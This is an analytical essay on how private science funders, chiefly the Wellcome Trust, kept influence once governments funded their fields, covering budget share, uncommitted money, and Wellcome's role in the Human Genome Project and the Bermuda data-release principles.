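# Scientific fields where philanthropic funders stayed influential after governments arrived, and whether AI safety could be one

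## What it means for a funder to dominate a field

Science philanthropy is private giving that pays for research, through grants from foundations, gifts from individual donors, or money that charities collect from the public. It has started many scientific fields but remained the leading funder in few of them. Usually a foundation pays for the first posts and laboratories in a subject that no government agency yet considers its responsibility. As the subject produces results and attracts students, governments or companies come to spend far more than the foundation ever did, within a few decades. The foundation then leaves or stays on as a minor funder.

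Foundations led the funding of American medical research until federal money overtook theirs after the Second World War. *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a short history from CSPO, a science-policy centre at Arizona State University, compares more than $1 million of Rockefeller spending on medical research in 1902 with the $50,000 that the federal government gave in 1904 to the Hygienic Laboratory, the forerunner of today's National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Rockefeller Foundation says it closed its molecular biology programme in 1951, after 18 years, once government and industry had begun to pay for the field.

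A government's share of research funding can also fall. The US federal government paid for 76 percent of basic research (research aimed at understanding rather than at a product) at universities and nonprofit institutes in 1965 and 51 percent in 2023, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance (2025), which promotes private giving to science.

Economists' standard explanation for why research needs funders other than companies is market failure, in which private buyers and sellers supply less of something than its total benefit to society would justify. Published knowledge is a common example because it is a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and people who haven't paid are hard to exclude. Research also produces externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the transaction, as when a vaccine protects the buyer's neighbours.

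American spending partly fits the theory. NCSES, the US government's statistics office for science, reports in *Indicators 2026* (2026) that basic research made up 6 percent of business research and development (R&D) in 2023, compared with 24 percent of federal R&D commitments in fiscal 2024. But business R&D budgets are so large that this 6 percent still came to about a third of the country's basic research funding. Whether the market will pay for a given kind of research therefore needs checking field by field.

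Unlike most, a few private funders seem to have stayed influential after governments began funding their fields. They include the Wellcome Trust and Cancer Research UK in Britain; the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Gates Foundation and the donors behind several large telescopes in the United States; and the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark. Their histories bear on whether private money could keep a leading role in AI safety research, the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems.

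These funders are included because philanthropy stayed important in their fields, so they can show how a funder managed to last but not how often funders do. They can also mislead about causes. Several have an endowment, which is invested wealth whose returns pay for a funder's spending, so that it need not raise money each year. An endowment alone doesn't explain why they stayed, since the Rockefeller Foundation also had one and left molecular biology.

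Dominance also counts as "lasting" only in a mature field, meaning one with its own departments, journals and careers, and regular government or industry funding. Anyone can lead a subject with twelve researchers by paying eight of them. A private funder faces serious competition for the lead only once the field is mature.

A funder can lead a field in budget share or in agenda-setting power. Budget share is the fraction of a field's total research spending in a year that comes from one funder or one kind of funder. Agenda-setting power is a funder's ability to change which questions, methods or rules a field adopts, who works in it, or what other funders then pay for.

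A funder can have the most influence on academic science without spending the most on science overall. Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, describes the United States before the Second World War, when government and industry spent more on science than the foundations did. But government and industry designed and carried out that research themselves, and affected academic science mainly by employing its graduates. The foundations had the most influence in the universities because they paid academic scientists directly and supplied many of the ideas and policies that shaped their work.

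### Budget share

A funder's budget share is what it spends on the field in a year divided by what everybody spends on it that year, and neither amount is a plain fact that one can look up.

Philanthropy's share of American research funding depends on what is counted and how. Philanthropy paid for an estimated $27.0 billion of basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit research organisations in 2024, or 21 percent of the total, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026). The federal government paid for half. The same $27.0 billion is less than 3 percent of all American R&D, which NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) puts at an estimated $993 billion for 2024, because that larger total includes companies' product development. In the accounts of universities alone, NCSES credits nonprofit organisations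 with 6 percent. Those accounts leave out independent research institutes, which receive a good deal of philanthropic money, and they count what a university spends from its own endowment as the university's money.

Endowments are the main difficulty with the numerator, because it is unclear whether a laboratory funded today by the returns on a 1920 gift counts as philanthropy. *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation* (Conn, Cowhey and colleagues, 2025), an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, counts such funding. For 2022, it adds the $7.3 billion that nonprofit funders gave to universities, the $9.4 billion they gave to research institutes, and a quarter of the $22.7 billion that universities spent from what official statistics class as their own funds, for a total of $22.4 billion. The quarter is an estimate of how much of that university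 spending came from past gifts. If it were half, the total would be about $28 billion. Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* puts philanthropy's share for 2023 at about 15 percent without endowments and about 21 percent with them.

Other researchers start from the recipients. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022), an analysis of tax records, estimates philanthropic support at about $30 billion a year, close to what NIH gives out. But this figure covers money offered to research institutions, a broader category than money spent on research.

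For a single funder, the borders of the field matter even more. If a foundation spends $40 million a year on one parasitic disease and everyone else together spends another $40 million, the foundation pays for half the field. If the field is instead all American biomedical research, the foundation's share is much smaller. CSPO reports that foundations spent $4.3 billion on that research in 2007, just over 4 percent of the total, which implies a total of roughly $100 billion. The same foundation would pay for 0.04 percent of it.

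Telescopes add a further complication because spending on them is so uneven over time. A donor who builds one very large optical telescope may account for most of the world's spending on such instruments in the peak year of construction. Fifteen years later, when the observatory needs mainly staff and repairs, the donor's share may be tiny. In both years, the donor would account for only a very small share of spending on astronomy as a whole, which also covers satellites, radio dishes and thousands of salaries. An average over a decade or more gives a fairer figure for such fields.

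With this much freedom, an advocate could make almost any funder look dominant or trivial. A workable rule is to include in the denominator every other funder a scientist could have applied to after one turned the project down. The rule also guards against reading too much into national averages. Murray (2012), in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, found that donors strongly favoured translational medical research, which turns laboratory findings into treatments, and cautioned that they may ignore other important fields. An average of 21 percent can therefore include subjects with a lot of private money and others with hardly any.

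### Agenda-setting power

No set of accounts records who set a field's direction. There are some things an outsider can check, though.

**Did other funders follow?** In 2011, the Gatsby and Kavli foundations and the Allen Institute for Brain Science held a meeting on what neuroscience and nanoscience might do together. Conn and colleagues describe that meeting and its follow-up as the catalyst for the BRAIN Initiative, a large research programme that the US government and private funders support jointly. The foundations may have led the way, but the order of events fits equally well if many neuroscientists had seen the same opportunity and the foundations were just the quickest to organise a meeting. A government programme that copied a foundation's design in detail would be better evidence that the foundations led, as would officials saying on record that they would not otherwise have acted.

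**Did the funder control a facility, a dataset or a rule?** This is the easiest test to apply, because contracts and grant conditions record who had control. The owner of the only instrument of its kind decides who uses it. A funder that requires every grantee to release data changes their habits and often those of their collaborators. Control gives a funder little power when researchers have equivalent alternatives, such as similar telescopes at three other observatories.

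The most important question is whether the work would have happened without the money, which nobody can observe directly. Partial evidence includes whether the scientists had already failed to get money elsewhere, whether a rival group was close behind, and what became of the applicants the funder narrowly rejected. Often the most likely conclusion is that the money made the work happen a few years sooner, which can be very valuable even if it didn't change the field's direction.

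Spending patterns alone will rarely show whether a funder dominates a field. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) examined who paid for research on CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, at the University of California and at the Broad Institute, Harvard and MIT. Government agencies had supported the research at every level, while philanthropic funders concentrated on developing the technology and put less into the underlying biology. *Funding CRISPR* raises the possibility that this private money changed the direction of publicly funded science as well as assisting it. But grant records would look much the same whether funders were steering a promising technology or following it. Interviews with the researchers and the foundations, which the study proposes as a further step, might help distinguish the two.

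### Who holds the uncommitted money

A funder with a small share of the budget can influence how the rest is spent, and this seems to be partly because its money is uncommitted. Uncommitted money is not already needed for existing salaries, facilities and programmes, so it can be used to start something new.

A large budget can leave a funder with little money for new projects, so its size is a poor guide to how many the funder can start in a given year. Until 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026), NIH typically approved a grant for several years, often four or five, but paid it one year at a time. NIH nearly always paid for the later years, though it had no legal obligation to, so part of each new budget was already committed to earlier grants. In 2025 NIH started to pay more grants in full at the outset.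 The stated purpose was to stop "encumbering large portions of each year's appropriation" with projects from earlier years. During the switch, the success rate for research project applications fell from 19 to 13 percent on a similar overall budget, although a rise in the number of applications may explain some of the drop.

Some invented numbers make the point more exactly. A field spends 100 units a year, and one foundation pays 20 of them.

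| Funder | Total | Committed | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Whole field | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The foundation's budget share is 20 percent, but it holds 20 of the 30 uncommitted units, or two thirds, which is the more useful figure for predicting what will be new in the field next year. If a new line of research costs 5 units a year, the foundation can start four, while all other funders combined can start two. Young scientists with unusual ideas and departments deciding whom to hire will notice this.

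Indirect costs can increase the foundation's influence further. These are the costs of buildings, administration and services that a research project uses but its grant often does not fully cover. They made up 28 percent of the $33 billion that NIH awarded in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the foundation pays only for the research itself, and indirect costs run at the NIH proportion, the host universities must find nearly 8 more units (20 × 28/72), most likely from the 10 that were still free. The foundation would then in effect direct almost 28 of the 30 uncommitted units. The universities could refuse the grants for this reason, in which case the foundation would direct none of those units.

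Another reason to doubt the two-thirds figure is that committed money eventually becomes available again. If the 70 units were all five-year grants with staggered starts, 14 would come up for renewal every year, and an agency that wanted to change course could redirect all 70 within five years. The foundation can move faster, but it has much less influence if the agency disagrees. The foundation also depends on the committed money, which pays for the laboratories and most of the people that its projects need. Losing the 70 units would nearly end the field, a much greater harm than the drop in new ideas from losing the foundation's 20.

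The foundation may instead pay for exactly what the agencies were about to support with their 10 free units. The agencies then spend those units on something else, and the foundation has added money without choosing the direction. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that private money replaces public money for a purpose instead of attracting more.

The last difficulty appears in the second year, when the four projects that the foundation started have staff to pay and need all 20 of its units. To have uncommitted money again, the foundation must get richer, drop the projects, or find someone else to take them over. Handing them over is often the most attractive option, since the work continues and the foundation can spend its money elsewhere. But it can also leave the foundation with a small share of the funding in a field that it started. A funder's low budget share in a mature field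 may therefore mean that it has lost its influence, or that it used its influence well by getting others to take over its projects.

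## How the Wellcome Trust grew to rival the Medical Research Council

The Wellcome Trust is a British charity that funds medical research from an endowment of about £40 billion. Its closest public rival is the Medical Research Council, the government agency that funds medical research in Britain. In the mid-1990s the Council was clearly the larger funder. Wellcome, as the Trust now calls itself, spends about three times the Council's core budget, although a good deal of that money goes abroad or to things other than research. The two funders' spending within Britain is much closer.

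### From one drug company to a portfolio

The Trust began as the owner of a single drug company, the Wellcome Foundation. Henry Wellcome, an American, had founded the business with his compatriot Silas Burroughs, and by 1924 he was its only shareholder. He spent its dividends on his non-commercial interests, according to the Science Museum Group's *The Wellcome Foundation Limited 1924*. When he died in 1936, his will left the shares to trustees, who had to use the company's income for medical research and the history of medicine, according to Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industry.

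The Independent's *Charity and company move along diverging routes* reports that the company was the Trust's only asset for the next fifty years. A funder in that position can spend little more than its company's dividends, which depend on how well the company's drugs sell and how much its managers want to reinvest. During the first thirty years, the Trust's grant-making was small enough for a few trustees to consider every application themselves. According to Wellcome's own history, the Trust funded new laboratories and academic posts, particularly in pharmacology and tropical medicine, then turned towards supporting individual researchers in 1967.

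The Trust sold its stake in the company in three steps. In 1986 it sold 21 percent of the shares on the stock market, mainly to help the company, which could use tradable shares to buy other firms. The sale also gave the Trust its first cash to invest elsewhere. In 1992 it sold half of its remaining shares, which left it with 39.5 percent of the company. In January 1995 it accepted a £9.4 billion takeover bid for the company from Glaxo, a larger drug maker. Times Higher Education's *Wellcome's sale boosts balances* (1995) put the Trust's proceeds at £3.5 billion, of which £1 billion was cash and the rest shares in the merged company.

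By then the company was bringing the Trust little income for its value. The Trust's income was approaching £300 million a year, and The Independent estimated that barely a fifth of it came from the company. So the stake for which Glaxo would pay £3.5 billion was bringing in about £60 million a year. At the average yield on London shares, a little over 4 percent, £3.5 billion would bring in about £140 million.

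People at the time expected a slightly smaller gain. Times Higher Education thought the sale could add £60 million a year to medical research funding. *A Wellcome injection of funds* (Wilkie, 1995) reported that the Trust's director, Bridget Ogilvie, expected to have about 20 percent more to spend the following year, which on £300 million is also £60 million.

The larger increase came later, from investment growth. The Trust was worth £6.8 billion after the Glaxo sale. By 1999 it had £12 billion and was spending £400 million a year, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest medical charity*. It then owned only 4.7 percent of Glaxo Wellcome. Its investments reached £39.9 billion in September 2025. Civil Society's *Wellcome’s investments near £40bn as charitable spending rises* (2026) puts the average return since 1985 at 13.2 percent a year.

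Owning a portfolio also let the trustees treat investment gains, as well as income, as spendable. The Charity Commission's *Wellcome Trust* entry for the year to September 2024 shows no donations and £477 million of investment income, about a third of the £1.45 billion the Trust spent on charitable activities. Investment gains of £1.56 billion more than covered the rest. When the Trust's only asset was the company, turning gains into grants would have meant gradually selling control of it.

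Selling the company did not necessarily make the Trust richer than keeping it would have. Share prices rose a great deal over those decades, and one very successful drug might have earned as much as the portfolio did, but after the sale the Trust no longer needed such a drug.

Wellcome's spending now depends on how its investments perform. Research Professional News' *High investment returns prompt “ambitious” spending plans at UK’s largest charity* reports that Wellcome promised to spend £16 billion over ten years because its investments had grown from roughly £29 billion in 2020 to £38.2 billion. Wellcome reports that it spent £1,916 million in 2024/25, the plan's third year. That is 4.8 percent of its investments, well below their return of 11.7 percent a year over the previous decade. A long fall in share prices would make the plan harder to sustain, and one of Wellcome's own investment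 chiefs has called the near-term outlook "increasingly challenged".

### When the lines met

In January 1995, Times Higher Education expected the Trust to spend £156 million on medical research that year. The Council had spent £246 million the year before. Two months later, Wilkie wrote that the Trust could outspend the government on medical research. He was describing what its new wealth allowed it to spend, since an extra £60 million would still have left it £30 million short of the Council's figure.

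The best later figures come from the UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023), which counts research awards within the UK and adjusts them for inflation. They appear in the table between the 1995 figures and the most recent headline figures.

| Year | What the figures count | Wellcome | Council | Wellcome as a percentage of the Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
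| 1994/95 | Medical research spending at the time (Council: previous year) | £156m | £246m | 63 |
| 2004/05 | Direct awards in the UK, 2022 prices | £312m | £477m | 65 |
| 2014 | Direct awards in the UK, 2022 prices | £432m | £737m | 59 |
| 2018 | Direct awards in the UK, 2022 prices | £565m | £734m | 77 |
| 2022 | Direct awards in the UK, 2022 prices | £451m | £713m | 63 |
| 2024/25 | Wellcome's worldwide charitable spending; Council's core budget | £1,916m | £615m | 312 |

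Wellcome's total spending probably overtook the Council's in the late 1990s. Wellcome was spending £400 million a year by 1999, while the Council's direct awards in Britain were still below £380 million in 2004/05, not adjusted for inflation.

Wellcome spent less than the Council on research in Britain in every count up to 2022, when it spent 63 percent as much, the same share as in 1995. The 2022 figure covers only direct awards, which pay for particular projects and programmes and leave out infrastructure, on which Wellcome spends heavily. With infrastructure and other indirect support included, Wellcome's UK total for 2022 rises to £640 million. The Council's rises to either £767 million or £830 million, because two of the Collaboration's tables disagree, but both figures are higher than Wellcome's.

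Wellcome's UK research funding for 2024/25 has to be estimated. Its *Grant funding data for 2024/25* shows that 56.4 percent of its active grants, by value, support work in the UK. Applying that share to the £1.3 billion of new grants it awarded that year gives about £730 million. Applying it to the whole £1,916 million gives about £1,080 million, which overstates research funding because the total includes policy and influencing work. New awards also vary with the timing of large grants, and the same share of the previous year's £1.5 billion would be nearly £850 million.

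All of these exceed the Council's core budget of £615 million, which fell to £602 million in 2025/26, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI budget quells fears over dual support research system*. But the core budget understates what the Council spends. Since 2018 the Council has been part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for state research funders. UKRI's *2025-26 budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025) lists £773 million for training and £2,025 million for shared programmes and facilities outside the individual councils' budgets, and some of this presumably reaches medical research. Wellcome and the Council probably now spend about the same in Britain, with Wellcome perhaps slightly ahead.

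Wellcome now matches the Council, but the state still spends far more than Wellcome on health research. The Department of Health and Social Care, which mainly funds research close to patients, spent £1,144 million on research in 2022, more than either Wellcome or the Council. Its direct awards had more than quadrupled in real terms since 2004/05. Largely for this reason, Wellcome's share of direct awards by the same twelve large funders fell from 23 to 19 percent, even though its spending grew. In 2022, Wellcome funded about 15 percent of the public and charitable health research counted by the UK Clinical Research Collaboration, and about 6 percent of the estimated £10.1 billion total that includes companies' research.

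Wellcome has a clearer advantage in uncommitted money. UKRI explains that by the start of a financial year it has already legally committed, advertised or announced nearly all of its budget. The Medical Research Council's *Minutes of Council Business Meeting March 2025* (2025) record that no "material headroom" is expected until 2027/28. Wellcome also has commitments, with £7.3 billion in active grants, most lasting several years. But its governors can decide to spend more when its portfolio has done well, while the Council must wait for ministers to provide more money. Wellcome's advantage is a little smaller than this suggests, because scientists with new ideas can still apply for money that UKRI has advertised but not yet awarded.

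### Dividing and sharing the work

In 1995 the Trust funded neither cancer nor AIDS research because it thought both already had plenty of money. Cancer researchers disagreed. Nicholas Wright of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund told Times Higher Education that another cancer charity was turning away top-rated projects for lack of money.

The boundary was also hard to keep. The Trust paid for a national survey of sexual behaviour that Margaret Thatcher had personally vetoed as prime minister. The survey was directly relevant to how AIDS might spread. This is a very clear case of private money changing what research happened, since the government had already refused the project.

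Wellcome and the Council overlapped more than they divided the work between them. *Most UK scientists who publish extremely highly-cited papers do not secure funding* describes research councils as the funders of underpinning biology and the health department as the funder of treatment evaluation and health services research. Charities provide nearly half of the money for research into the causes and detection of disease and the development of treatments. But these are tendencies of whole groups of funders. Wellcome and the Council both fund a lot of basic research, so a biologist turned down by one can often apply to the other.

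Wellcome and the Council also jointly funded the Sanger Centre, a genetics laboratory near Cambridge, and both support the Francis Crick Institute in London. In September 2025 the Council held £57 million in active grants from Wellcome.

The Trust and the Council differed mainly in whom they answered to and how far ahead they could plan. The Council was accountable to Parliament through a minister, while the Trust was accountable only to its trustees. More than a third of the Trust's grants ran for five years or longer. Ogilvie told Wilkie that this gave scientists time to think and the chance to do risky work. Colin Dollery, dean of medicine at London University, thought the Glaxo money would give the Trust "immense power" over the direction of national research, and that it would therefore have to behave almost like a government agency. He expected it to do so responsibly.

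### Whether Wellcome's money lets the state spend less

In 1995 some people suspected that the Trust was crowding out public money by providing "deficit finance" for work that the government should have funded. The suspicion had some basis, because in its policy statement the Trust promised long-term support for university research to try to offset falling government support. Ministers have less reason to avoid a cut when they know a charity will make up part of it.

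When Wilkie raised the charge, Ogilvie answered indirectly, speaking of partnership with the government and criticising it for not looking far enough ahead. Her example was retroviruses, which few people had seen any point in studying until HIV turned out to be one. She wanted the research councils to be free to maintain such expertise before anyone could name a use for it. Her argument partly answers the charge, because it gives the state its own reasons to fund basic research however rich the Trust becomes, but it doesn't show that ministers would act on them.

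Spending data only weakly support the critics' view that Wellcome's money displaced the Council's. If it had, the Council's awards should have lagged when Wellcome's grew and recovered when they shrank. Between 2004/05 and 2009/10, however, both grew quickly in real terms, Wellcome's UK awards by 37 percent and the Council's by 54 percent. From 2014 to 2018, Wellcome's awards grew by 31 percent while the Council's stayed flat, as the critics would predict, but public and charitable health research funding as a whole grew little in those years. Between 2018 and 2022, Wellcome's awards fell by 20 percent and the Council's fell slightly too. Changes in how funders classified their awards may explain part of these movements.

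Government and charity funding of medical research seems not to have displaced drug companies' own research. Using British data for 1982 to 2012, Sussex, Feng and colleagues (2016) found in *Quantifying the economic impact of government and charity funding of medical research* that each extra £1 from government and charities was followed by £0.83 to £1.07 more from companies. But their main model adds government and charity money together, so it can't show whether one replaces the other.

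Wellcome now answers its critics by publicly pressing the government to spend more. The June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets, promised £86 billion for research and development over four years. In *Spending Review 2025*, Wellcome's published analysis, Smith argued that this amounted to standing still. The previous government had planned to reach £22 billion a year in 2024/25, then delayed the target to 2026/27. Under the new plans, spending would not reach that level until 2029, by which time inflation would have removed most of the increase. Smith also expected a further squeeze on research council grants, because the science department's budget was to be frozen for a year, and criticised the cut in research spending within overseas aid from £800 million to £400 million. Wellcome's chief executive, John-Arne Røttingen, called the plans "a reduction in ambition".

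Wellcome has its own interest here, because its British grants go mostly to universities and institutes that also rely on public money. Smith noted that 72 percent of higher education providers faced a deficit in 2025/26. Wellcome could not replace the state, since its worldwide spending is less than a tenth of the £20.4 billion that the government budgeted for research and development that year.

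## The Wellcome Trust and the human genome

The Human Genome Project was an international effort, begun in 1990 and completed in 2003, to sequence, or read, the roughly three billion bases (chemical letters) of human DNA. Wellcome paid for about a third of the sequencing, and governments, mainly the American one, paid for nearly all the rest. The project shows how far a funder can set a field's direction while paying less than half the cost.

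### A British sequencing centre

The Trust joined the project after an American entrepreneur, Frederick Bourke, tried to hire two of its most important scientists to sequence the human genome for a private firm. John Sulston, at the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, and Robert Waterston, at Washington University in St Louis, were sequencing the DNA of a nematode worm with money from the Council and NIH. James Watson, who led NIH's genome programme, warned the Council that it could lose Sulston, and the Trust agreed in 1992 to help pay for a British programme. Morgan (2011), who managed the Trust's part in the project, gives this account in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*.

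The Trust had just refused to fund the sequencing of the worm genome because it saw no clear medical use for the results. The human genome was a more attractive proposal, and the Trust had new money from selling shares in its drug company. It was also looking for a flagship project, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of the Human Genome Project's rules on sharing data.

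The Trust set up its first research station because no university could provide a building quickly enough. Morgan and Sulston considered a poultry research centre before the Trust bought a former engineering laboratory at Hinxton, near Cambridge. The first staff of the Sanger Centre moved in during March 1993, and by the end of the year it had more than 80. The Council paid for sequencing the worm, while the Trust paid for yeast and human DNA, with some extra money from NIH. The Trust at first committed to funding the sequencing of a sixth of the human genome.

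Britain would probably have done little human sequencing otherwise. In 1996 the Council did not expect to spend significant amounts on it.

### The Bermuda principles

In February 1996 the Trust brought about 50 scientists and officials from the main laboratories and funding agencies to a hotel in Bermuda. With 99 percent of the genome still to sequence, they wanted to avoid doing the same parts twice and had to decide when to release the data. Since 1992, NIH and the US Department of Energy, which had proposed a genome project first, had given their grantees six months to release theirs.

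Sulston and Waterston proposed a much shorter limit. Large laboratories would put every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 bases online, preferably daily, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. Attendees also agreed that nobody should patent raw sequence whose function was unknown. Daily release helped enforce this, since an inventor usually can't patent what is already public.

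The idea of daily release came from the worm researchers, who shared unfinished data to catch errors and divide up the work. The Council and NIH had paid for their project, which the Trust had turned down.

Several leading scientists objected. Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, stayed away from the meeting and later explained that a laboratory needed more than a day to check whether its machines had worked properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of the Institute for Genomic Research in Maryland, argued in the journal *Science* that the rule suited a few large centres and should not bind everyone. Immediate release could also invalidate even well-founded patents in the many countries that, unlike the United States, did not let inventors apply up to a year after publication.

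The official reports described the vote as unanimous, though Olson doubts that even a majority agreed. In any case, most of those who raised their hands had no power to commit their governments. The principles became binding through grant conditions, which the Trust and NIH both adopted in 1996. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gave NIH grantees the right to seek patents, so NIH could not forbid them. It instead told grantees that raw sequence was inappropriate for patenting and that it would monitor their patent applications.

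Foreign governments needed more persuasion:

- **Germany** had promised a group of drug companies three months' privileged access to its data, after a period of up to six months in which the scientists could keep it confidential. In March 1997 Francis Collins, who ran NIH's genome institute, and Aristides Patrinos, his counterpart at the Department of Energy, wrote that a country with such a policy was not really taking part in the project. One of Germany's own sequencing leaders, André Rosenthal, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories.
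- **Japan** reviewed finished sequence before releasing it, which could delay publication for months. Collins, Patrinos and Morgan sent a similar letter in March 1998. The Japanese agency let its scientists follow the principles without ever formally adopting them.
- **China** had to accept daily release before it could join in 1999.

Sequencing centres at first released data more slowly than the rule required. The Sanger Centre itself was releasing data weekly a month before the Bermuda meeting, and in 1997 some centres managed only once a quarter. By 2000 the project was publishing each new stretch of sequence within 24 hours, according to the Sanger Institute's *Two-thirds of Human Genome Given to Researchers Worldwide* (2000).

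The Trust had a large role but shared it with others. It called the first meeting and paid for most of it, employed one of the two scientists who proposed the rule, and quickly made its own grantees follow the rule. But the NIH funded most of the other scientist's work. The threat to exclude Germany also depended on the American agencies, because little of the project would have existed without them.

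### May 1998

Two years later Venter announced that he would sequence the human genome privately. Perkin-Elmer, a maker of laboratory instruments, would invest $200 million over three years in a new company, soon named Celera Genomics. BioWorld reported that the company planned to sell the data and patent some of the genes. Venter promised to release data every three months, though he had no obligation to do so.

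The day after Celera was formed, the Trust doubled the share of the genome it would pay to sequence, from a sixth to a third. This added £110 million over seven years and brought its total commitment to £205 million, according to the Sanger Institute's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (1998). The Trust also said that it was prepared to challenge patents based on sequence alone, and that it would open talks on sequencing up to half of the genome in Britain. A charity can hardly assess a £110 million grant overnight, so the Trust was probably already discussing a larger commitment. Celera's launch may have influenced the timing and combative tone of the announcement more than the amount.

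American genome scientists heard the news at the annual genome meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. Eisen (2011) recalls in *Fun with a scanner* that copies of the press release circulated there. The offer to do half the work in Britain must have been awkward for the US agencies, because if they gave way to Celera, a foreign charity would be left leading a project they had started.

The agencies became more ambitious afterwards. The original plan was to finish in 2005. In September 1998 the project's leaders promised a "working draft", a version with gaps and errors, by 2001, and in 1999 they brought the date forward to 2000. They credited the sequencing centres' efficiency and accuracy over the previous year, but some researchers also credited the race with Celera, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*. Celera's launch and the Wellcome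 Trust's reply came too close together for the dates to show which had more effect on the Americans.

More direct evidence comes from the Department of Energy. In 1998 Patrinos and others there considered working with Celera, partly because they felt NIH had taken credit for a project the Department had launched. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the plan collapsed once the Trust's leaders found out about it. But they also give a second reason, based on the geneticist Thomas Caskey's recollection that NIH controlled the money.

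The race ended in a negotiated tie in 2000. Morgan notes that Celera eventually placed its sequence in the public database too.

### Who paid for what

The Sanger Centre produced about a third of the human sequence. NIH and the Trust together funded 90 percent of the human sequencing. If the Sanger Centre's third cost about a third of the money, the Trust paid for about 33 percent and NIH for about 57 percent. The Department of Energy and the governments of Germany, Japan, France and China funded the remaining 10 percent. The Department's share was much smaller than in the 1990 plan, which gave it one dollar for every two that went to NIH.

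Wellcome's budget share looks very different if one counts something else.

| What is counted | Wellcome | Other funders | Wellcome's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sequence produced | One third | Two thirds | 33% |
| Awards to four main centres, 1999 | $77m | $81.6m (NIH) | 49% |
| Whole project, as planned | About $330m | $3bn (US government) | 10% |

In 1999, at the start of full-scale sequencing, NIH awarded $81.6 million to three American centres and the Trust released £48 million to the Sanger Centre for the next 12 months, according to the Sanger Institute's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999). This comparison assumes that the American awards also covered about a year, and it leaves out the Department of Energy's laboratories and the smaller countries.

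The last row compares the Trust's £205 million, converted at the exchange rate of the time, with the original American plan of $200 million a year for 15 years. Besides human sequencing, that plan paid for maps, new machines, the genomes of five other species and studies of ethics. The Trust concentrated its money on sequencing the human genome when that part of the project was growing fastest. This seems to be how a funder that covered perhaps a tenth of the total cost gained nearly equal standing with NIH.

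### Would the project have survived without Wellcome?

In Wellcome's own account, it doubled its commitment in response to a company's plan to sell access to the genome. Tim Hubbard, who joined the Sanger Centre in 1997, recalls that people there wanted to guarantee a public version. Morgan complains that Victor McElheny's history, *Drawing the Map of Life* (2010), relies mainly on American interviewees and pays little attention to the other countries. Morgan had helped to run the work he was defending, but a third of the sequence is a large contribution to neglect.

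Several American participants thought NIH's control of the money settled the matter. Patrinos said NIH could easily have ignored the Department of Energy if the department had protested about data release. Olson called it a "foregone conclusion" that the project would follow Collins's wishes, because Collins basically controlled the American funding. Olson hated the Bermuda principles, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how firmly NIH supported them.

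The project would probably have continued without the Trust. Congress had been paying for it for a decade, and NIH funded several other large centres. But someone would have had to replace a third of the sequencing. Based on the 1999 figures, NIH would have needed to nearly double its awards to the main centres, just as sceptics were arguing that a company could do the whole job faster. A later finish seems more likely than abandonment, though a delay of several years might have strengthened the sceptics' argument.

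The data would probably have become public as well, but more slowly. Collins says that by 1991 or 1992 he already saw no justification for holding back sequence of unknown function. The drug company Merck, which feared its rivals' patents, was paying Waterston's laboratory to publish fragments of human genes within 48 hours. Neither Collins's view nor Merck's funding depended on the Trust. Still, many delegates in Bermuda would have been happy with a release deadline of a month or longer, and they might have got one without the Trust's meeting and its early grant condition. The public project would then have looked more like Celera, which promised quarterly releases, and would have been harder to defend in 1998.

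The Trust's decision in 1992 may have mattered more than the famous one in 1998. If Sulston and Waterston had gone to work for Bourke, the public project would have lost two of its best sequencers, who were also the strongest advocates of daily release. NIH might have kept Waterston anyway, since it was already funding him. Sulston had fewer alternatives, because the Council could not afford a large human sequencing programme alone.

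### Who pays for British genomics now

Wellcome kept funding genome research after the draft human genome was published. In 2001 it backed a five-year plan worth £300 million, according to The Scientist's *Sanger Institute looks to the future*. The Sanger Centre, by then renamed the Wellcome Trust Sanger Institute, moved on to studying gene function, cancer and other species.

The institute is now a charitable subsidiary wholly owned by Wellcome, whose chief executive chairs the institute's board. The *Annual Report and Financial Statements* of Genome Research Limited, the company that runs the institute, lists income of £180.3 million in the year to September 2025, 74 percent of it from Wellcome. Wellcome's core grants came to £132.5 million, more than a fifth of the Medical Research Council's core budget. Grants from all other funders, including the research councils, came to £30.6 million.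 Devex's *Wellcome's top grantees in fiscal year 2024-2025* puts Wellcome's spending on the institute higher, at £205 million, which presumably includes more than core grants.

The institute's financial security depends on one funder, Wellcome, which awarded it £560 million for 2021 to 2026 and later raised the award to £619.5 million. When the institute's trustees signed the 2025 accounts, Wellcome had not formally agreed what would follow in October 2026, and had given them a letter of support that ran only to the end of December. From October 2027, the two plan to replace the five-year awards with a three-year budget reviewed every year. Wellcome would then commit less money far in advance, leaving the institute with less certainty about its funding. The institute also wants more money from other funders.

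Outside the institute, Wellcome works alongside the government. UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers and is one of Wellcome's *Major initiatives*, began as a joint venture with the Medical Research Council and other public funders. Genomics England, which sequences the genomes of National Health Service patients, belongs to the Department of Health and Social Care. In the 1990s Wellcome paid for most of the human sequencing done in Britain. It still pays for most of the work at the country's best-known genomics institute, but the government now decides how widely sequencing is used in ordinary medical care.

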